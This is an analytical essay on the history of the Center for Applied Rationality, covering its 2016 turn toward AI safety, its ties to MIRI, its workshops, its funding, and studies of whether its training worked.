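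A defender replied that some problems are important enough to work on without clear feedback, and cited the Future of Life Institute, whose leaders had attended CFAR and whose conference had led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million to AI safety. By Salamon's own distinction, that is signal boosting. It shows that people in CFAR's network could win support for a cause, but not much about whether anyone reasoned better about it. Nobody answered the objection about measurement, which I think was the strongest one raised.

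One person commenting on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* had greatly enjoyed a workshop that May. They wrote that they had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be". The commenter was sceptical of much of MIRI's work and embarrassed by AI safety's reputation among their friends. Other readers said they would stop donating, and one offered to give more than before to any cause-neutral replacement. Salamon answered that the public workshops would continue, at least for now, with less direct focus but about as much development work. She valued an independent community of people doing varied things, and CFAR still needed the fees.

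Owencb proposed satisfying both sides by having two organisations. The charity evaluator GiveWell had faced a similar choice and split off Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a wider remit, rather than change direction itself. Owencb thought that a new group should take on reasoning about AI, while the general rationality group kept the CFAR name, which was worth more to it. Without a split, outsiders would suspect a hidden agenda in even the most neutral class, and participants would feel pressure to accept that AI safety mattered instead of thinking it through. Splitting would also be easier early on than later.

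Salamon guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff to run a good separate organisation, and said that CFAR still had an interest in the wider community. She did mention one small spin-off, Convergence, which Julia Galef was about to start. It would arrange double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and academia, operate under CFAR for the time being, and take no position on AI.

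Salamon's answer about money was reasonable given CFAR's finances a year earlier. But owencb's argument closely resembles the original one for separating CFAR from MIRI, and CFAR was now giving up part of what that separation had achieved.

### How new was the focus?

One cynical commenter suspected that AI had been the plan all along. Salamon wrote in the announcement that CFAR had been "backchaining partly from" AI safety since before the subject became fashionable, meaning that it had decided what to do partly by working backwards from that goal. Her title was less definite than many people assumed, and one reader realised only after reading the comments that it was not "CFAR's new focus: AI Safety". Salamon added the phrase "our aim is explicitly AI Safety" in a clarification after talking to visitors at an open house, and deleted it when owencb questioned the framing.

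By late 2013, MIRI's leaders already saw CFAR as doing a job that MIRI needed done. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a meeting that October between MIRI's leaders and three outside critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky said MIRI's tactics were to hold research workshops and hand community growth over to CFAR as far as possible. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser said MIRI had spent most of its history partly on community-building and rationality training, which groups such as CFAR were now doing. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon later said that she worked on CFAR from 2012 to 2020, at first at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to provide a community where people working on AI risk could feel less alienated.

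CFAR described its mission more broadly to other people. *Metrics and Milestones*, an undated CFAR grant proposal, gives the mission as "pointing competent people at important problems" and making those people more capable, and names no particular cause. CFAR planned to track participants' satisfaction, effectiveness and attempts at altruism.

The founders also differed on this. In a footnote to the 12 December post, Salamon said that she had "goofed this up historically", most notably with Valentine Smith and Galef, who had joined in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed poor planning rather than deviousness, and compared it to telling a friend that a project will be done by Tuesday and then not doing it.

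Her explanation is believable, particularly as nobody forced her to bring the matter up. But people notice a missed deadline quickly, while this misunderstanding lasted about four years and helped CFAR attract staff, donors and students who might otherwise have stayed away. The December announcement mostly made public a motive that Salamon and MIRI had long held, but it was a real change for Smith, Galef and the participant from the May workshop.

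### The AI programmes

CFAR's work with AI researchers began before the announcement, with the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program. CFAR for ML Researchers was for people already working in machine learning, and the Workshop on AI Safety Strategy was for people deciding what the field as a whole should do. According to a Future of Life Institute newsletter, MIRI staff attended a strategy retreat that CFAR ran in early 2017.

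By 2019, CFAR was also running AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a workshop series that overlapped with MIRI's hiring. Salamon, who sat on MIRI's board, helped with both. CFAR relied almost entirely on word of mouth for its standard workshops but did some direct outreach for the summer programme and the computer science workshops.

Instructors at the computer science workshops supplemented the standard techniques with some philosophy to clear up a confusion they often met there but rarely elsewhere, about how words can refer to things at different levels of abstraction. They also distinguished explicit knowledge, which a person can state and defend, from tacit knowledge, such as a researcher's early hunch that a question is worth pursuing. They didn't want engineers to treat hunches as worthless just because nobody could yet put them into words.

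The same concern led CFAR to circling, a group exercise in which people say what they think someone else is feeling and that person tells them whether they are right. A staff member said that promising researchers seemed bad at sensing what was going on in a colleague's mind, which made it harder to share half-formed ideas. The LessWrong user Said Achmiz asked why anyone should trust the feedback, or expect the skill to carry over to research. Another staff member had defended circling because it gives people immediate feedback on their guesses, but replied that looking for such feedback was only a rough way to choose which practices to examine further, and did not assume the feedback was reliable. In a separate exchange about workshop venues, a staff member described most of what CFAR knew as "trade knowledge", which came from experience and trial and error rather than from rigorous tests.

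By 2019 the staff spent much less time on circling, partly because its main enthusiast had left. One staff member conceded that CFAR had for a while employed a few people who seemed to value circling for its own sake and sometimes talked about it in unhealthy ways. As the lawyer had predicted, concern about AI research influenced which techniques CFAR explored, although in this case it led the staff towards methods that many people in AI safety distrusted.

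CFAR's funding also changed. *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future*, an archive of CFAR's blog, gives revenue of about $2.2 million for 2018, compared with running costs of around $0.5 million in 2015. Half of the 2018 revenue was general support from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that funds work on existential risk. In 2016, Salamon had given workshop fees as one reason to keep teaching the public, and a grant of that size weakened that reason.

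### How staff described the mission in 2019

In December 2019, CFAR's staff answered questions on LessWrong during another fundraiser. One of them said the closest description of CFAR's purpose was "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios", a name the staff had been joking about for months. Singularity scenarios are futures that advanced AI transforms very quickly. The staff member wrote that people who begin to take them seriously often find it more disorienting than losing a childhood religion. They may, for example, get so caught up in whether the world is a simulation that they become confused about ordinary events. CFAR tried to pass on what had helped others before them keep the true parts of common sense.

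The standard workshop had changed much less than this description suggests. Dan, a staff member since 2012, said it had been roughly the same since 2013. According to another answer, CFAR had always concentrated on intensive help for small numbers of people and had never expected its methods to work for the general public. When someone asked how its results compared with those of self-help seminars, a staff member said they had basically no idea how it would do on happiness, productivity, relationships or income, because CFAR mostly wasn't trying to improve them. They expected it to do better at helping people notice confusion, communicate subtle intuitions and work in technical fields that don't yet have settled methods.

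CFAR had come to teach less forecasting, the skill that "Brier boosting" was named after. A staff member agreed that it had mostly stopped teaching explicit probabilities in favour of skills such as forming hypotheses, updating on evidence about crucial questions and "not going insane when thinking about x-risk". Alyssa Vance had urged more work on forming hypotheses in a comment on the 2016 announcement. The staff member would rather make safety researchers much better at any of these other skills than make them much better calibrated. But CFAR might be wrong about what researchers needed, and plausibly it should move some way back towards forecasting, parts of which would be fairly easy to teach. At least five of CFAR's seven core staff had practised calibration themselves.

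## What CFAR achieved

Supporters credited CFAR with improving participants' thinking, bringing more and better people into AI safety, and developing a method of rationality that others could learn. CFAR could achieve one of these without the others. For example, a workshop might steer dozens of people into AI research without improving anyone's judgement. CFAR's most careful study mostly measured how satisfied and organised people felt a year later, rather than any of these three outcomes.

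### Did participants think better?

In 2012, CFAR ran a small version of the trials that MIRI had promised. It randomly admitted 15 of 32 applicants to its first camps, kept the other 17 as controls, and surveyed both groups again a year later. Income, happiness and exercise did not visibly improve, but CFAR found gains in emotional stability and self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to handle challenges). However, the staff had asked so many questions that they expected any positive result to be a fluke, and they were mainly looking for hypotheses to test later. With groups this small, a trial can reliably detect only differences of at least about one standard deviation, several times larger than most training produces.

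The 2012 study also contained CFAR's most direct attempt to measure epistemic rationality. Staff interviewed people about intellectual topics before the camps and scored their reasoning. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR never did the follow-up interviews. It was also slow to publish the study's other results. When someone from a comparison group complained in 2015, a staff member agreed that holding the results back had been a mistake.

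CFAR did not repeat the random assignment, because that would have meant finding people who wanted to come and then keeping them away for a year. Instead, *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) compared the same people before and after a workshop. Dan Keys, a CFAR researcher, surveyed 196 people shortly before workshops held between February 2014 and April 2015, and 135 of them answered again about a year later. The effects below are in standard deviations of the "before" scores. Positive numbers are improvements, except for hours worked, where it isn't clear that more is better.

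| Measure | Change after about a year |
|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects | 0.45 |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Reasoning puzzle | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Conversations about biases, flaws and strategy | 0.02 (not significant) |
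| Hours worked | −0.10 (not significant) |

Only a few questions tested reasoning, and Keys learned almost nothing from them. He included four biases or reasoning errors, but he could not detect three of the biases even before the workshop, so he could not test whether the workshop reduced them. The fourth question was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but most people say that it is impossible to tell. Half of the sample answered the puzzle before the workshop, and 34% got it right. The other half answered it afterwards, and 43% got it right. With about 60 people in each half, these results are compatible with anything from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 26.

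The gains in the rest of the table are harder to dismiss, and Keys checked the main reasons for doubting them. To test whether people who got nothing from the workshop had ignored the second survey, he followed up with participants from two workshops until 88% had answered. The average effect on a combined score in those workshops was 0.54, the same as in the full sample. Participants also seem unlikely to have been improving anyway, since those who answered after 15 months had gained no more than those who answered after six, and conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at that age.

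That check can't rule out another explanation, that people sign up when their lives are going badly and then recover. Such a recovery could be complete within six months and look the same at 15 months. Against this explanation, Keys cited a poll of CFAR staff, who thought on average that participants arrived at a slightly high point, and noted that many people sign up months ahead. Neither is a good substitute for a control group.

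The reliance on self-report is a bigger problem. Keys warned that a workshop can change what people think the right answer is, and he singled out the questions about planning for obstacles and putting emotions to use, both of which CFAR teaches. Those questions contributed to the two largest effects in the table. I'd guess that CFAR did make many people somewhat more organised and content, since the gains are broad and several come from established questionnaires, but the true effects are probably smaller than those reported.

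Individual accounts are consistent with this. A participant from May 2013 wrote a year later that he now hardly ever forgot appointments or lost track of letters, problems he had tried and failed to fix by himself. Someone who had just attended a workshop commented on CFAR's 2013 appeal that the organization aimed to create "guardians of humanity" but had so far mainly helped people with their own life problems.

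In the LessWrong discussion *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a reader asked why CFAR's later impact report had left out the standard personality measures. Keys replied that CFAR still collected them, but mainly as a sanity check that the workshop was doing something. Results arrived months late, it took several workshops to separate a real change from noise, and nobody could trace an effect to a single class. These are good reasons not to use such measures for guidance, but they also mean that instructors had to rely on their own impressions.

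### Did more people work on AI safety?

After 2015, CFAR paid more attention to what its alumni went on to do. In a survey that began in May 2016, it counted people with an "increase in expected impact". Staff read each person's answers and judged whether their current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Of the workshop participants surveyed, 18% met all three criteria.

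The third criterion is meant to capture what would not have happened without CFAR, but it relies on people's memories of why they changed course, as interpreted by CFAR, which hoped to take credit. A comparison group would have helped a lot, because AI safety was growing quickly in those years and CFAR attracted people who were already interested. If 10% of similar people who never attended had made an equally good move, CFAR could claim credit for 8 of the 18 percentage points, or only 3 if the figure were 15%.

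In its impact report, CFAR (2017) found three strong predictors of such an increase: attending alumni events or volunteering, moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, and prior involvement with effective altruism or the rationality community. The average increase was largest among people who worked with MIRI or other AI and effective altruist organisations. These results are consistent with CFAR's main contribution being to introduce people to a community and its employers, but also with people already heading for AI safety passing through CFAR on the way. One reader of the report counted 159 alumni with some increase and about 22 with very high impact, and asked what CFAR had counted as affecting someone.

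The most impressive claim is about the Future of Life Institute, whose founders included CFAR alumni and whose conference in Puerto Rico led to Elon Musk's $10 million pledge. CFAR (2017) covered the institute in case studies published that January, along with MIRI and Arbital, an online discussion platform. In each case, CFAR tried to compare what happened with a guess at what would have happened without CFAR. That is the right comparison, but CFAR chose alumni who were already doing relevant work, so the cases can't show how often attending a workshop led to anything.

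Still, CFAR's role would matter even if it deserved only a little of the credit. CFAR cost about $0.5 million a year to run at the time. If it made the pledge even 5 percentage points more likely, it moved about as much money towards AI safety, on average, as it spent in a year. But nobody has a good way to tell whether the right number is 5 points, 50 or zero. The institute evidently thought well of CFAR, since in July 2015 it recommended a grant of $111,757 for a workshop for 45 promising AI students.

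MIRI's hiring is more direct evidence. Nate Soares credited the 2015 summer programme with at least one hire that MIRI would not otherwise have made. CFAR and MIRI ran eight AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops in 2018 and many more in 2019, partly to recruit for MIRI. So CFAR very probably brought some people into AI safety sooner, or into different jobs. No study examined whether they reasoned better than the people MIRI would otherwise have hired.

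In late 2017, Salamon told potential donors that CFAR was probably among the best ways to turn money into talent for AI risk work, because extra donations would pay for more free programmes. She added that she knew of no good way to measure or establish this, and that many people would disagree.

### What the funders thought

Open Philanthropy, CFAR's largest institutional funder, had doubts about CFAR from the start. In July 2016, it gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years for general support. According to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Open Philanthropy had reservations about CFAR's management and saw "only limited improvements" over the previous two years. The possible exception was the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which Open Philanthropy understood to have been fairly successful at recruiting. It gave CFAR another $1 million over two years in January 2018 and an exit grant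 of $375,000 in February 2020, meant to cover about a year of operations.

Open Philanthropy also gave about $1.2 million, a third of its total of roughly $3.6 million, for summer programmes, mainly SPARC (the camp for high-school students) and a European counterpart. Only part of the total, then, can be read as a sign of confidence in the adult workshops.

Trouble in the alumni community also cost CFAR money. In September 2018, CFAR disbanded a volunteer council that dealt with disputes among alumni, after the council badly mishandled allegations of harassment against a community member. CFAR apologised and ran no fundraiser that year. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of Effective Altruism Funds, gave $150,000 in April 2019 to help CFAR get through the resulting shortfall without major cuts. The fund recommended another $150,000 in August, but a private donor paid it instead. The Survival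 and Flourishing Fund supported CFAR for longer, giving over $1.6 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum.

These decisions are evidence of what informed people believed, and those people disagreed. None of the funders had a controlled measure of CFAR's effect on AI safety, because none existed.

### Did CFAR find a method?

One commenter on the 2013 appeal thought that CFAR's training was worth funding mainly for the research it could pay for, rather than for what it taught at the time. The commenter saw the workshops as a place to experiment, and thought the benefit would come when someone developed a kind of training that clearly worked.

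After a workshop in Seattle in 2017, CFAR staff and alumni instructors spent several days trying to rebuild the curriculum, possibly from the ground up. *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* records that very little about the main workshops changed as a result, though CFAR did start a "Tier II" workshop for people who had already taken a main one. The curriculum may have stayed stable because it works well, or because nobody has evidence strong enough to justify changing it.

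Salamon leaned towards a version of the second explanation. In June 2022, she wrote in *Comment reply* that CFAR had got "less far" than one might have hoped in developing an art of rationality that helps with problems like AI risk. She called her reasons personal guesswork.

Salamon's central complaint was that classes survived because instructors found them convincing, students liked them, and the staff liked how the students changed, but rarely because they had helped somebody make long-term progress on a problem outside the classroom. Checking for such progress is slow and often unpleasant, and it does little to impress anyone, so an instructor who skips it will produce more classes and more popular ones. She had originally hoped that participants' own goals would provide the test. But for most of those goals, people could more easily feel they were making progress by persuading themselves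 or others than by understanding the physical world better.

She had also hoped that caring about AI safety would keep the teaching honest, since only techniques that worked would help. In practice, it took far too long to find out whether a technique had helped with AI safety, while CFAR could tell within a weekend whether participants had become more worried about AI, more impressed with CFAR, or more willing to defer to MIRI. Salamon said that these quicker results had guided her own choices.

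Her main example was internal double crux, the one-person version of the technique. She had based it on what mathematicians do when they accept a proof but keep questioning themselves until the theorem feels obvious. At AI workshops, she used it to take many people through a 90-minute session on whether AI risk was real. She sincerely meant it to improve people's thinking, but it became prominent at the workshops largely because people often came out taking the risk seriously. In hindsight, she suspected that it had often let the talkative part of a person's mind overpower the rest. One person who had burnt out on AI safety work used it to get over his reluctance, went back, and burnt out again about a year later.

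The lawyer had predicted this bias in 2016, and it shows why Salamon's promises that year gave so little protection. Suppose instructors try ten techniques in good faith and keep the three that most often leave people worried about AI. Those three may be the best at helping people see the truth, or they may equally be the best at helping people talk themselves into things. The instructors would see the same results either way, so they could choose badly while keeping every promise about honest teaching.

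Salamon also broke the promises more directly. She wanted participants in the computer science workshops to see how well she and her colleagues could think, because MIRI's research was secret and participants could not judge it themselves. So she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet about her own views when they might look foolish or conflicted with MIRI's. This broke her 2016 pledge that CFAR would do nothing that worked less well once participants understood it, since her display of competence depended on hiding her ignorance.

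Later in the same thread, around August 2025, someone who had helped run CFAR's events wrote that many of the staff had sincerely tried to make participants saner, and had succeeded in teaching useful skills. But the commenter said that some of the staff, including the commenter, had also tried to influence what participants did with their lives, and had drawn them into ways of finding meaning that made them "easier to influence and control". The commenter would not have described it that way at the time, and only later recognised that it conflicted with making people saner. Another former employee, who had worked there from 2017 to 2021, said that CFAR had repeatedly tried to agree on its purpose and had largely failed.

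Salamon's explanation is candid and fits the record, but it assumes that there was a much better art of rationality to find. The reader gjm had offered her a simpler possibility, that whatever holds people back is very hard to fix by training. She left it out of her reply, which covered only the hypotheses she thought at least partly right. The modest effects in independent trials give gjm's suggestion some support. If gjm is right, better feedback would mainly have helped CFAR see sooner that it was making little progress.

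Others in the thread thought she was too harsh. One, who had seen the European workshops, said that CFAR had got "quite far" and had learned an impressive amount about teaching for such a small organisation. He especially valued the balance of the curriculum, because people's faults can cancel out. Suppose a project is worth 100 and costs 60. Someone who undervalues distant rewards may think it is worth only 50, but if they also underestimate the cost at 40, they will still make the right choice and go ahead. If they then learn only to estimate costs accurately, they will give up, because 60 is more than 50. He worried that groups which borrowed single CFAR classes would do this kind of damage.

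Another participant had gained a lasting sense of agency from the workshops, but would have been surprised if most people had. A former staff member thought that readers underestimated how ambitious the project was, and that the training might take ten years to show results. She also thought that CFAR had given in to outside pressures, partly through cowardice. A less sympathetic commenter had asked various people how CFAR expected its methods to produce change, and never got a clear answer.

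One reader had hoped for "rationality trials", challenges that are hard to game and that predict success elsewhere, as boxing matches do for fighters. Someone familiar with CFAR replied that many people there had looked at the idea briefly, found it hard, and moved on to something more promising. This seems to me the most serious omission. Even a crude test would have given instructors something to look at besides whether students were pleased or persuaded.

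Most of the successes Salamon lists involve people or particular tools. She thought the workshops often made people more reflective for at least four days, and to a lesser extent for months afterwards, and that they brought together many people who were glad to meet. She still valued inner simulator, goal factoring and double crux. She also valued "focused grit", spending five minutes by the clock on a problem before calling it impossible, and Focusing, a technique from the philosopher Eugene Gendlin for noticing when a question or concept is slightly wrong. She valued Focusing partly because it had helped with research at MIRI, the kind of test she wished CFAR had used more.

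### CFAR since 2020

The pandemic stopped the workshops a few months after Open Philanthropy's exit grant. In June 2020, CFAR announced a sabbatical for staff to read, learn and consider online classes, mentoring or helping other organisations. By September it was trying out one-to-one coaching.

Small workshops had resumed by 2022, some of them run by a new group that might separate from CFAR. Salamon described two held that spring and summer as experiments in keeping people "outward-directed". Participants would investigate something, build something, or otherwise pay attention to the world, rather than reshape their habits to fit someone else's plan. She wanted any future version of the main workshop to avoid what had gone wrong with self-help movements since the 1960s, but she did not want CFAR to become more conventional. She suspected that copying ordinary management and public relations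 had helped suppress independent thought, and that the spirit of rationality had been more alive in the rationality community of 2008–2010 than at CFAR in 2018.

CFAR now describes its aim on its mission page as creating an arena where "rationality geeks" can compare notes on how their minds work and how they have tried to improve them. It operates mostly remotely, with around eight part-time curriculum developers, and also houses a few other projects and researchers. Having part-time staff fits Yudkowsky's idea, which Salamon praised in 2022, that anyone who teaches rationality should also do serious work in another field, where results can show that they are wrong. But CFAR still develops its classes mainly by trying them on volunteers and its own staff and by running workshops, which provides much the same evidence that Salamon had found too weak.
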